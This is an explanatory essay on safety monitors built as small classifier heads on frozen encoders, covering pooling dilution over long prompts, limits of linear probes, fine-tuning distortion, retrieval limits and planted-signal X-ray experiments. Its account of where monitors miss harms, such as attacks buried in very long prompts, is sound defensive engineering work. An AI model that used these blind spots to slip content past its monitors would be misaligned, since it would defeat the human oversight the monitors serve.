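# When frozen general-purpose embeddings miss what a safety monitor needs to see

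## How a monitor is built on frozen features

A safety monitor is a program that checks a stream of images, texts or sensor signals and raises an alarm when one looks harmful, such as a scan showing a tumour, a forged photograph, or a request for help with a cyberattack. Most builders take a large model already trained on a broad collection of data and train a small classifier on its output. The large model, called the encoder, turns each input into vectors, which are lists of numbers. The small classifier is called the head. An encoder is frozen when the builder does not change its weights, the numbers it learned in training, for the new task.

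The design takes little compute and works well on many tasks. But a head can use only the information that reaches it, and the people who trained the encoder usually did not have the monitor's target harm in mind. When a frozen monitor misses something, the builder has to work out whether the cause is the encoder, which may need further training, or a part of the system that is easier to fix.

### From input to alarm

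*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes an image encoder with 6.7 billion weights that Meta trained without human labels, largely on pictures from public Instagram posts. Software scales a picture to a fixed size, often 224 by 224 pixels, and the encoder cuts it into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. Each square is a token, the unit an encoder processes. (In text, a token is a word or a piece of one.) The encoder outputs a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token. Encoders of this type also output a few summary vectors that belong to no particular spot in the picture, as *Beyond Classification* (Banerjee et al., 2026) explains for models of tissue slides. An input's embedding is the vector, or set of vectors, that the encoder outputs for it.

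For text, the encoder is often the language model that the monitor protects. As the model processes a prompt, it computes internal vectors, called activations, for each token. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used activations from a middle layer of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

A long prompt can produce a million token vectors, but an alarm depends on one number. Pooling reduces the token vectors to one vector or one score, for example by averaging them or taking the maximum. *LoFi RADIO* (2026), which grades how badly artefacts spoil brain scans of newborns, uses a simple version. It runs the encoder on each slice of the scan separately and averages the slices' summary vectors, so that 384 numbers represent the whole scan.

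The pooled vector x then goes to the head. The simplest head is a linear probe, which computes a score, w·x + b, from a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates and compares it with a threshold. Training finds the weights w and the constant b that give harmful examples high scores and harmless ones low scores. For a DINOv3 vector with 4,096 coordinates, that means learning 4,097 numbers. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) used a larger head with about 2.1 million weights on the same 4,096 coordinates, which is still some 3,000 times smaller than the encoder. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) caution that if the head is powerful enough, its success may reflect what the head itself has learned rather than what the encoder's vectors contain.

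The head learns from labelled examples, which may differ from the inputs the monitor receives in use. This difference is called a distribution shift. For instance, Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts padded with whole code repositories, often more than 900,000 tokens long.

The last step is to set the threshold, which fixes the monitor's operating point, meaning its true-positive rate (the share of harmful inputs that set off the alarm) and its false-positive rate (the share of harmless inputs that do). The alarm may block the request, call a person, or start a check that uses more compute.

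### Why builders leave the encoder alone

One run of a frozen encoder can serve many monitors, because each further task adds only a head. Siméoni and colleagues make this a main argument for frozen encoders. Reusing a language model's activations saves even more computation, because the model has to compute them anyway to answer. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate that a separate filter adds about 25% to the main model's running cost when Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku screens for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while their linear probes add practically nothing.

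A small head also needs fewer labelled examples than a large network and trains quickly. Builders can store the embeddings once and retrain the head on them as often as they like. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probe designs from 100 random starting points and kept the best, which would take far more compute with a model the size of Gemini.

If the encoder is also the chatbot, any change to its weights changes the chatbot. Cunningham and colleagues list three drawbacks: side effects on the chatbot's performance, less freedom to patch it later, and added complexity in an already complicated training process.

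Builders may lose accuracy by keeping the network frozen. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods on 6,163 image patches of lung nodules, some of them malignant. Training a linear head on the frozen network involved 131,329 weights and took 26 minutes, while training the whole network involved 46 million weights and took 73 minutes. The frozen version reached an AUROC of 0.595 and the fully trained one reached 0.900. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful example scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. This is one dataset and one fairly small network, and the gap is often much narrower. Still, a builder who had tried only the frozen version might have concluded that the scans contained almost no sign of malignancy.

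### Four places where a harm can drop out

The input is the earliest point where information can be lost. Scaling a chest X-ray down from 2,240 pixels across to 224 shrinks a speck ten pixels wide to a single pixel, blended with its surroundings. If that erases the speck, no later step can restore it. The solution is a better sensor or a larger input image. DINOv3 divides a 512-pixel image into 1,024 squares, compared with 196 for a 224-pixel image.

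An encoder can lose information that is present in its input. Siméoni and colleagues saw this while training DINOv3. As training went on, a linear classifier on the summary vector kept getting better at identifying what a picture showed, but a linear layer that used the patch vectors to outline objects got worse after roughly 200,000 steps. In the largest model, its performance fell below its early level. The patch vectors had become more similar to the summary vector and carried less information about their own parts of the image. The team fixed this by adding a training objective that keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the model. Without the fix, a monitor for small local defects built on this encoder would have performed worse even as the encoder's classification accuracy rose.

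Pooling can dilute a signal that is present in the token vectors. The simplest case is averaging over a very long text that contains one bad passage. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, a linear probe with averaging missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of attacks inside very long prompts. They trained another probe the same way but scored each prompt by the peak of a running average over its tokens. This probe missed under 2% of the long attacks, so the activations did contain the signal. But its false alarm rate on long harmless prompts was almost 14%, compared with 0.5% for the averaging probe.

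The last place a miss can occur is in the head and its threshold. A linear head computes a weighted sum of the features, which cannot express every pattern, and a harm may lie in a combination of details that are each innocent alone. Lee and Kondor tested heads on whether separate tokens in a text agree with each other. A head that could also multiply features together beat the linear one by 17 to 20 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100) across several sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. Both heads used the same encoder, so the linear head was the bottleneck. The threshold alone can also cause a miss. If the alarm starts at 0.95, a harmful prompt that scores 0.93 goes unflagged even though every earlier step worked.

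Fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the encoder's weights, is clearly warranted only when the encoder loses the relevant information. Even then, a different encoder or a different layer of the same one may be enough. Fine-tuning can also partly make up for crude pooling, because the encoder can learn to include the relevant fact in every token's embedding, but replacing the average with a better pooling method takes much less compute. It is safer to change one part at a time.

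### What a builder can change

The options run from a single number to every weight in the encoder.

1. A new threshold. This requires no training at all. It trades misses against false alarms and cannot improve how the monitor ranks inputs.

2. A new head. The builder retrains it on fresh or better labels, or picks a more flexible type. The embeddings stay as they are.

3. New pooling. A maximum, a moving window or a learned weighting takes the place of the average. This works only if the builder still has the token vectors, since nobody can recover them from a stored average.

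4. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. The original weights stay fixed and training adjusts small added matrices. Where a layer multiplies by a matrix W, the adapted layer uses W + γBA, in which B and A are thin matrices and γ is a constant. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers; with a thickness (the "rank") of 8, B and A hold 65,536 between them. The paper that introduced the method, *LoRA* (2021), reported up to 10,000 times fewer trainable weights than full fine-tuning on the language model GPT-3. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that it matches full fine-tuning of language models on small and medium datasets and falls behind when the data exceed what the added matrices can store.

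5. Partial fine-tuning. The builder retrains some of the encoder's layers, usually the last ones. Cunningham and colleagues branched off a copy of the final layer and retrained only that, which left the production model alone and still came close to a fully retrained classifier. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear further gain.

6. Full fine-tuning. Every weight can move. This gives the most freedom to fit the task and takes the most memory. Phuntsho and colleagues warn that with little data the network may memorise its examples, and that it may lose abilities it had before.

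7. Continued pretraining. Before training any head, the builder trains the encoder further on unlabelled data from the target domain. Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Stop Pretraining*, found that this helped language models on eight classification tasks in four domains, with few labels as well as with many. *Who Needs Labels?* (2026) did the same for images. On wildlife-camera photographs that differed from the training data, it raised the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms on a scale of 100, from 11.3 to 16.9. That is a sizeable gain on a score that remained poor.

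Moving from new pooling to LoRA adds the most work, because monitors can no longer all share one run of the encoder. LoRA's small added matrices change the encoder's weights and therefore its vectors, so the builder has to run the adapted layers separately for this monitor or retrain every other head that depends on them. It is also hard to guess which encoder suits a task. *LoFi RADIO* compared ten frozen encoders under identical conditions because the best one could not be reliably predicted.

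### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Suppose a chatbot receives a million prompts a day, 100 of them harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones at a 1% false-positive rate. The monitor correctly flags 90 prompts, but it also flags about 10,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. A reviewer would find about one harmful prompt in every 112 flagged.

Rates this low do occur. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.01% of messages, or one in 10,000, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.05% contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. At the higher rate, one in 23 of the same monitor's alarms would be a real case.

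AUROC reflects almost none of this. It is also the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. Drawing that curve with straight lines through the monitor's operating point gives an area of 0.945. A better monitor that catches the same 90% at a false-positive rate of 0.1% would raise 1,000 false alarms a day instead of 10,000, but its AUROC would be only 0.950.

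AUROC can even give the worse of two monitors the higher score. Suppose a monitor scores 1% of harmless prompts, perhaps questions from security students, above every harmful prompt, and scores the other 99% below every harmful prompt. Its AUROC is 0.99. But if the staff can handle only 5,000 false alarms a day, a rate of 0.5%, it catches none of the 100 harmful prompts, while the monitor with an AUROC of 0.945 catches about 45.

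Cunningham and colleagues measure the area under the ROC curve on a logarithmic scale, over false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10%. Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold by weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. False alarms affect people doing legitimate work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the biology blocks on its model by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms.

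The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what an alarm does. Wrongly blocking 10,000 users a day is a serious failure. But if each alarm only sends the prompt to a stronger classifier that uses more compute, as in the system that Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes, the same 10,000 false alarms mean that classifier has to check 1% of the traffic.

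## What theory says a fixed embedding can and cannot pass on

The head of a frozen monitor computes its score from the embedding alone, and information theory caps how good that score can be. Call the input X, its embedding Z and the harm label Y. The mutual information I(X;Y) measures, in bits, how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, state the relevant law, the data processing inequality: computing on data cannot raise its mutual information with anything else. A monitor computes twice, once in the encoder and once in the head, so

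I(score;Y) ≤ I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

Suppose an encoder gives 30 out of 100 harmful images exactly the same embeddings as 30 harmless lookalikes. Any head, however large, must give both images in a pair the same score. The monitor can miss those 30 harmful images or flag the lookalikes along with them, and training the head on more labels will not separate them. Fine-tuning the encoder might, because it produces a different function of X. The second inequality still applies, so fine-tuning cannot recover a speck that disappeared when software shrank the picture.

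Some different pictures must have exactly the same embedding. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 1.2 million bits, while a vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes 65,536, so a great many possible pictures share each embedding. But nearly all possible pictures are random static, and the photographs a monitor receives may well all get different vectors. An embedding probably seldom loses all information about a harm. More often, it keeps some information that the head cannot use.

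### Information that is present but hard to read

Xu and colleagues illustrate the problem with intercepted messages in code. Their mutual information with the enemy's plans is high, since unlimited computation would decrypt them, yet someone without that computing power learns nothing. Their alternative measure, usable information, therefore fixes in advance a family V of predictors that the reader may use. H(Y|Z) is the lowest average of −log p(y) that any predictor in V can reach when it sees Z, where p(y) is the probability it gave to the true label. H(Y) is the same quantity for predictors that see nothing. Usable information is the difference:

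I_V(Z→Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z).

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear heads, it is the information a linear probe can extract from the embedding.

The gap between mutual information and usable information can be as large as possible. Suppose an embedding holds two coordinates, a and b, each +1 or −1 with equal chance, and an input is harmful exactly when a and b match. The embedding has one bit of mutual information with the label, because a and b together determine it. The usable information for linear heads is zero, because every weighted sum of a and b has an AUROC of 0.5. Adding the product ab as a third coordinate lets a linear head classify every input correctly.

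Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality, since computation has raised the amount of usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) says the new feature creates no information and only makes existing information easier to use. *Conditional probing* (2021) notes that two embeddings that can be converted into each other without loss are equally useful when the head is unrestricted, so encoders differ in value to a builder largely because heads are small.

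Lee and Kondor, whose multiplicative heads outperform linear ones on the same activations, call a direction "probe-invisible" if moving an embedding along it doesn't change the score of any linear probe in a given set. For a single linear probe on 4,096 coordinates, these directions fill a space of 4,095 dimensions. Richer heads can detect more but need more weights. A head that can use every product of two coordinates needs about 8.4 million weights at this size, so Lee and Kondor use a compressed form that multiplies just a few weighted sums together.

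A head with more weights also needs more labels. Xu and colleagues prove that when usable information is estimated from N examples, the error typically shrinks like 1/√N, with a larger constant for a richer family of predictors. So a builder with 200 labelled cases may be unable to tell whether a flexible head has learned to detect the harm or memorised the cases. If the head does well on fresh data, the embedding contains the information, but if it does poorly, the information may still be there.

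### How pretraining can discard the detail

Many image encoders learn without labels. Software randomly crops, flips, blurs or recolours a photograph to make two altered copies, or "views", and training pushes the encoder to give both views similar vectors. Contrastive methods also push the vectors of different photographs apart, since otherwise the encoder could give every picture the same vector. If one coordinate records colour, it makes the vectors of two differently coloured views less alike and raises the training loss, so training tends to shrink it.

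von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, turned this intuition into a theorem. They treat each picture as the product of two sets of hidden factors: content, which stays the same in both views, and style, which may change. They assume that the factors vary continuously and that a smooth, reversible process turns them into pictures. Under these and some further conditions, an encoder that makes the views agree while spreading its vectors out as far as possible recovers the content, up to a reversible transformation, and separates it from the style.

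"Style" here means whatever the alterations vary, even if it matters for a later task. If a monitor relies on reddened skin, random recolouring turns its main clue into style. Random blurring does the same to the faint smoothing left by a retouching tool. *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning* (2022) explains this in terms of information: contrastive training tends to drop task-relevant information that appears in only one of the two views.

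An embedding can lose even a detail that both views share. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) explains that an encoder may tell photographs apart by an easy feature, such as colour, and ignore a harder one, such as shape. Adjusting the training task to bring out one feature often weakened another. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) proves that such suppression can occur at any embedding size when there are many irrelevant features and the alterations leave them mostly intact. One of its examples places handwritten digits on photographs of objects. The background alone identifies each picture, so training puts little pressure on the encoder to learn the digit.

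Encoders in use probably keep more than these results suggest. During pretraining, developers usually attach a small extra network called a projection head (separate from the monitor's own head), apply the loss to its output, and then discard it. *The Geometry of Projection Heads* (Chaudhry, 2026) gives the example of sorting cats by coat colour. Training with random recolouring would force an encoder without a projection head to ignore colour, but a projection head can do most of this instead. The data processing inequality guarantees that the encoder's vector contains at least as much information as the projection head's output, which is computed from it, but does not determine how much more. Chaudhry's analysis assumes that the projection head adapts faster than the encoder, and it does not guarantee that any particular detail survives.

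The pretraining objective may also affect how easily a small head can extract the information that remains in an embedding. Hackett, Thudumu and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Objective Matters in Extreme Low-Data FGVC*, graded flaws in emeralds with four frozen encoders of the same design. Linear heads reached an AUROC of 0.768 on an encoder trained with labels and 0.735 on a contrastive one. An encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures did better with a nonlinear head than with a linear one, reaching 0.713. These are modest gaps on one small dataset, but they suggest trying a second type of head before giving up on an encoder.

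### How averaging dilutes a small signal

A few lines of algebra show how large the loss from pooling can be. Projecting every token vector onto the direction the head uses turns each token into one number. In a harmless text, these numbers are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation s. A harmful text has the same noise, but k of its n tokens are shifted upward by d.

Averaging moves the harmful text's score by kd/n. The noise in an average of n independent numbers has standard deviation s/√n. Dividing the first by the second gives the separation between harmful and harmless texts, in units of noise:

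separation = kd / (s√n).

If the noise is normally distributed, the AUROC is Φ(separation/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, a harmful passage of ten tokens, each shifted by twice the noise (k = 10, d = 2s), has a separation of 2.0 and an AUROC of about 0.92 in a text of 100 tokens. In a text of 10,000 tokens, the separation falls to 0.2 and the AUROC to about 0.56. The passage would have to grow to 100 tokens to bring the separation back to 2.0. A harm that fills a fixed share of the text gets easier to detect as the text gets longer, because k grows along with n.

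A monitor could split the text into ten-token windows, average within each one, and use the highest window average as the score. The noise in a window average is s/√10, so a window that contains the whole harmful passage sits 2√10, or about 6.3, noise units above the rest, however long the text is. Longer texts have more windows, which makes it more likely that a harmless one scores high by chance, but this effect grows slowly. The largest of N independent normal values grows roughly like √(2 ln N), which is about 3.7 for 1,000 windows and 4.8 for 100,000.

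| Tokens in the text | AUROC with averaging | Caught by averaging at a 1% false-positive rate | Caught by the window maximum at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 | 37% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.56 | 1.7% | 98% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.51 | 1.1% | 87% |

This calculation assumes that the windows line up with the passage. In practice, a builder would start a window at every token to avoid cutting the passage in half. At 10,000 tokens, that means almost 10,000 windows instead of 1,000, and more chances for noise to produce a high score. Even if all the windows were independent, the maximum would still catch about 94%. Window length matters more than the number of windows. With one-token windows, the same harm rises only two noise units above the rest, and the monitor catches about 4%, hardly better than averaging.

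These calculations assume that tokens are independent, but the tokens of a real text share a topic and a writer, and the encoder's layers mix information between them. If every pair of tokens has a correlation of 0.01, the noise in the average stops shrinking at about a tenth of s, and the separation at 10,000 tokens falls from 0.2 to 0.02. Windows work less well when neighbouring tokens are correlated, because ten near-copies of one number carry little more evidence than one. Mixing can also help, because an encoder that passes information about a harmful passage to later tokens raises k.

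Assuming a normal distribution is also optimistic. Real harmless texts contain passages that look bad out of context, and taking the maximum score selects those passages. This is consistent with the many false alarms that Kramár and colleagues' running-average probe raised on long prompts.

### When fine-tuning damages good features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that fine-tuning an encoder can make a monitor worse on data unlike its training set. Fine-tuning is therefore a risky fix even when the encoder is at fault.

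In a small example, an input has two coordinates, and the correct output is their sum, x₁ + x₂. The pretrained encoder computes one feature, 0.71x₁ + 0.71x₂, which is proportional to the correct output, and the head multiplies that feature by a number v. In all the training examples, x₂ is zero. A linear probe learns v = 1.41, which makes the monitor right on every input, including inputs where x₂ is not zero.

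Fine-tuning starts with v = 0 and changes the head and the encoder together. The training examples produce no gradient for the weight on x₂, so it stays at 0.71. The weight on x₁ rises to about 1.13 because this helps fit the data, and v ends at about 0.88. Their product is 1, so the model fits the training data perfectly. But the weight on x₂ is now multiplied by 0.88 instead of the 1.41 required, so the model outputs 0.62 instead of 1 for an input of (0, 1). Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion, in which features change in the directions that the training data cover but not in the others, and a single head can no longer suit both.

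Their theorem covers inputs with d coordinates, a linear encoder that reduces them to k features, and a linear head. It assumes squared error, training in infinitely small steps, and training inputs that leave part of the input space uncovered. With L as the tuned model's average squared error on shifted data, at any moment of training,

√L ≥ √σ · [ (cos θ / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w‖) / (1 + ‖w‖)² − ε ].

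Here σ measures how much the shifted inputs vary in their least varied direction, and θ is the largest angle between the pretrained features and the directions that the training data do not cover. The norm ‖w‖ is the length of the true weight vector, φ measures how far the starting head is from the right one, and ε is the error in the pretrained features. The bound holds throughout training, so it still applies if training stops early.

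When ε is large, the right-hand side is negative and the bound rules nothing out. The theorem is therefore a reason for caution when fine-tuning an encoder whose features are already good, but it has little bearing on one that discarded the information about harm. In the same linear setting, Kumar and colleagues also prove that when the features are flawed, fine-tuning does better than a linear probe on data like the training set.

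The bound suggests making φ small, which can be done by training the head first with the encoder frozen, then tuning both together. In the small case above, the head reaches 1.41 in the first stage, leaving no error, so the second stage changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues' proof that this works covers only perfect features, where a linear probe would have been enough anyway. Their experiments on image classification with ten distribution shifts provide stronger support.

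| Method | Average accuracy on data like the training set | Average accuracy on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head first, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The gap was widest where the test data differed greatly from the training data. Models trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings scored 79.7% with a linear probe and 55.5% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning scored higher on two test sets built to resemble the training data closely, and it could also score higher when the starting encoder had weaker features. These scores measure accuracy at naming objects, and they may not predict how often a monitor misses at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

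Later work has made this two-stage remedy look less dependable. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, extended the analysis to LoRA and to Transformers, the design behind today's language models. They found another reason why the method protects features. Training the head alone makes its weights large, so a slight change in the features is then enough to correct the output. Large weights also make the model overconfident, so its stated probabilities differ from the true ones. Dividing the scores by a constant corrects this. In a two-class monitor, the correction does not change the ranking of inputs, but a threshold chosen beforehand needs to be reset.

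Fine-tuning can also fail when labels are scarce. *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) reports that tuning a whole vision model on limited data often noticeably reduced its performance, even when the head was trained first.

*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) covers the case that matters most for a monitor with a blind spot, in which a pretrained network has learned all but one of the features the task needs. A linear probe cannot supply the missing feature. Training the head before fine-tuning the whole network does not fix this, because the head learns weights that compensate for the missing feature. Those weights must change once the network learns the feature, and the old features are distorted in the process. In a simulation with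 20 known features, 500 input coordinates and 4,000 examples, this two-stage method did well at first and then got worse. By the end, it had distorted the old features about as much as ordinary fine-tuning had.

Their alternative is to let the encoder learn much more slowly than the head. In the limit where the head adapts instantly, they prove that the network learns the new feature and keeps the old ones. The number of examples needed grows with the number of input coordinates but does not depend on how many features the network already had. Penalising the distance between the encoder's weights and their starting values also worked well in the simulation. The proof assumes random Gaussian inputs and orthogonal features, so its setting differs from that of a real encoder. Still, a lower learning rate for the encoder is easy to try, though it makes training take longer.

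### A limit on matching by similarity

Some monitors have no trained head. They either compare each new input with stored embeddings of known harmful items, or embed a written rule and return the posts closest to it. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved a limit on such systems when each item has only one vector.

Take n stored items and require that for every possible set of k items, some query ranks exactly those k on top. Let all vectors have length 1, and let the chosen items beat the others by a score gap of at least 2γ. Then the queries for two different sets must lie at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the queries therefore do not overlap, and all of them fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing volumes in D dimensions gives

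(number of possible sets) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^D.

With γ = 0.1 and a million items, an embedding needs at least 12 dimensions for sets of two, 425 for sets of 100, and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. With ten million items, sets of 1,000 need at least 4,257 dimensions, more than the 4,096 of the largest embeddings commonly used in research.

Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT, with 50,000 short descriptions of people and queries of the form "who likes X?". Leading single-vector models struggled to place even 20% of the right answers in their top 100 results. The theorem probably doesn't explain this. When Weller and colleagues optimised the vectors directly, 12 dimensions were enough for the 46 descriptions that answer the queries, and the models they tested had at least 1,024.

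Later papers mostly attribute the failures to something other than dimension. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) proves that the dimension needed for the best possible embeddings grows only with the logarithm of the data size. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) froze the stored vectors of 20 datasets and searched for the best possible query vector for each question. On nearly all the datasets, these vectors would have found at least 95% of the right documents, while trained query encoders rarely found half. On LIMIT, one fine-tuned model was perfect on its training queries but found only 6.8% of the answers to new ones. So the stored vectors could support the search, but training failed to find a rule that turns new questions into the right query vectors.

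For rules with several conditions, though, a single vector may not be enough. In *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) studied queries that join several requirements, each of which an item can meet in several ways. A moderation rule such as "names a private person, and gives an address or a workplace" has the same form. They constructed cases in which a single vector needs a dimension that grows exponentially with the number of requirements. If each item is instead represented by many vectors, and each part of the query is matched with its best counterpart, the total size grows only polynomially. In their shopping test, fine-tuning narrowed the gap between the two designs but did not close it.

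None of this limits a monitor with one fixed head for one harm, because that head only has to draw a single boundary. The theorem of Weller and colleagues concerns systems that must be able to return every possible set, so it is relevant to monitors whose users keep writing new rules, or that search a large library for many different combinations.

### Which loss has occurred

A builder whose monitor misses a harm cannot use these theorems to find the cause, because the theorems depend on things nobody can observe in a working encoder, such as the distance between its features and ideal ones, or how its pretraining divided content from style. Mutual information would show whether the embedding contains any information about the harm, but Xu and colleagues note that it is notoriously hard to estimate for vectors with many coordinates. Weller and colleagues say their result proves that some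 combinations are impossible but does not predict which ones.

The same miss can also have several causes. An AUROC of 0.56 could come from an encoder that discarded the information about harm, a linear head that can't detect a pattern such as whether a and b have matching signs, or averaging over 10,000 tokens that diluted the signal. A builder can tell these apart by adding a signal of known size to the input and checking whether it is still present after each step.

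## Experiments that plant or remove a known signal

Experimenters who plant a signal know exactly how much evidence an input contains, which nobody knows when a monitor misses a real tumour or attack. They usually take harmless inputs, alter half of them in one precise way, and train a classifier at each stage of the pipeline to tell altered inputs from clean ones. For images, the stages are the pixels, the patch vectors nearest the alteration, and the pooled embedding.

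| Classifier on the pixels | On nearby patch vectors | On the pooled embedding | Likely place of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Fails | The input |
| Succeeds | Fails | Fails | The encoder |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Pooling |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | The monitor's own head or threshold, if it still misses |

The opposite design takes harmful inputs and removes only what makes them harmful. A monitor that responds to the harm should not flag the edited inputs. If it still flags them, it was responding to some other feature common in harmful inputs.

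As with any head, a classifier's success at detecting the planted signal is stronger evidence than its failure. But success shows that the embeddings carry the signal only if the two groups of inputs differ in nothing else. Otherwise the classifier may be using another difference.

### Tiny marks in chest X-rays

An early lung cancer can appear on an X-ray as a spot 4 millimetres wide, or about ten pixels in an image 1,024 pixels across. In *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026) took X-rays from three collections totalling 492,724 images and planted signals that ranged from much smaller than this to larger. Software altered half the images, each at a pseudorandom location in its central 70%. It kept the marks close to the image's most common grey level so that they would not stand out.

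The marks were circles with a radius of 1 or 2 pixels, and strokes and squares 4 or 8 pixels wide. The team also planted patches of blur, some smeared in one direction as a heartbeat or a breath would do. To imitate disease, they added a faint grid like fine scarring of the lung and a soft haze like the "ground-glass" areas that can be a sign of illness.

The team trained linear probes on whole-image embeddings from five frozen encoders. DINOv3 and its smaller predecessor DINOv2 learned from ordinary photographs, RAD-DINO from about 880,000 chest X-rays, and BiomedCLIP and MedSigLIP from medical or biomedical images paired with text. Other classifiers worked directly on the pixels, to check that the signals were visible there at all. These are the AUROCs on the collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH):

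| Planted signal | From the pixels | From the five whole-image embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Circle, radius 1 pixel | 0.978 | 0.500–0.524 |
| Square, 8 pixels | 0.992 | 0.500–0.604 |
| Blur, 4 pixels | 0.685 | 0.500 |
| Blur, 8 pixels | 0.983 | 0.500 |
| Faint grid, 32 pixels | 1.000 | 0.500–0.527 |
| Faint haze, 64 pixels | 0.741 | 0.519–0.588 |

The pixel scores for the circle and the square come from a ResNet-50, a fairly small image network, fine-tuned in full on whole pictures. The scores for the two blurs come from a ResNet-50 given a 32-pixel window around the altered spot, and those for the grid and the haze come from a linear classifier given the same window. On the 8-pixel blur, a linear classifier scored 0.498 while the ResNet-50 scored 0.983, so a team that had tried only the linear one would have wrongly concluded that the picture contained no sign of the blur.

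The same embeddings did well at ordinary diagnosis. Linear probes for an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and lung lesions reached AUROCs between 0.642 and 0.913, so a builder who checked only those scores would have had no warning about small marks. A robustness test would not have warned the builder either. When the team planted signals in the test pictures and reran the disease classifiers, each encoder's average AUROC changed by at most 0.0013. One would expect the same stability if the signals never reached the embedding, so it is not necessarily reassuring.

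Pretraining on X-rays did not help RAD-DINO, which has the same design, size and type of training as DINOv2 and differs mainly in the images it learned from. Both were near chance on the smallest marks. On directional blurs 64 pixels wide, RAD-DINO scored about 0.54 and DINOv2 about 0.61. The larger DINOv3 and MedSigLIP scored 0.69 to 0.77 on those blurs, but all five encoders were at chance on blurs 16 pixels wide.

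The study does not test whether fine-tuning the five encoders would have fixed this. The ResNet-50 shows that a fully tuned network can detect the marks, but it also differs from the five encoders in design and pretraining. A frozen ResNet-50 with self-supervised pretraining scored 0.500 on both small blurs, which makes the encoders' design an unlikely cause. However, the frozen network was given a whole picture 224 pixels across, while the tuned one was given a window around the right spot.

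Picture size could also explain part of BiomedCLIP's failure. It takes pictures 224 pixels across, and shrinking a picture to that size reduces a 4-pixel mark to less than one pixel. Picture size doesn't explain MedSigLIP's failure, because it takes pictures 448 pixels across, as the tuned ResNet-50 does. MedSigLIP scored at most 0.604 on marks that the ResNet-50 detected with an AUROC of at least 0.97.

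### Where the marks were lost

To find which stage lost the signal, Muthyala and colleagues trained region probes, which average only the patch vectors that overlap the alteration. These probes scored 0.99 or higher wherever the whole-image embedding was near chance. An average over all the patches did about as badly as the encoder's summary vector on the small blurs and the fine grid. The team concluded that the patch vectors keep the marks and that pooling loses them, as the dilution formula for averages predicts. If so, a builder could leave the encoder frozen and change only the pooling.

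There is good reason to doubt this for the smallest marks. Muthyala and colleagues define the region only for altered pictures, as the patches that overlap the alteration. They don't explain which patches the probe averaged in clean pictures, where there is nothing to overlap. If it averaged a few central patches in the altered pictures but, for example, every patch in the clean ones, it could separate the two groups by anatomy without detecting any marks.

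The scores suggest that something like this happened. On the 4-pixel blur, the region probes scored 0.994 to 1.000, while the ResNet-50 scored only 0.685 from the pixels around the blur. An embedding cannot contain more information about the blur than the picture does. A better network might beat 0.685, but BiomedCLIP's region probe scored 0.998 on a blur that had shrunk to less than a pixel, and it is hard to believe that a frozen encoder preserved near-perfect evidence of a blur that small.

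Another of the team's tests conflicts with these scores. They planted marks directly in the downsized image that each encoder receives, so the marks weren't shrunk. A 4-pixel mark was undetectable with either type of pooling, even though it was larger at the encoder's input than the blur that the region probes had detected almost perfectly.

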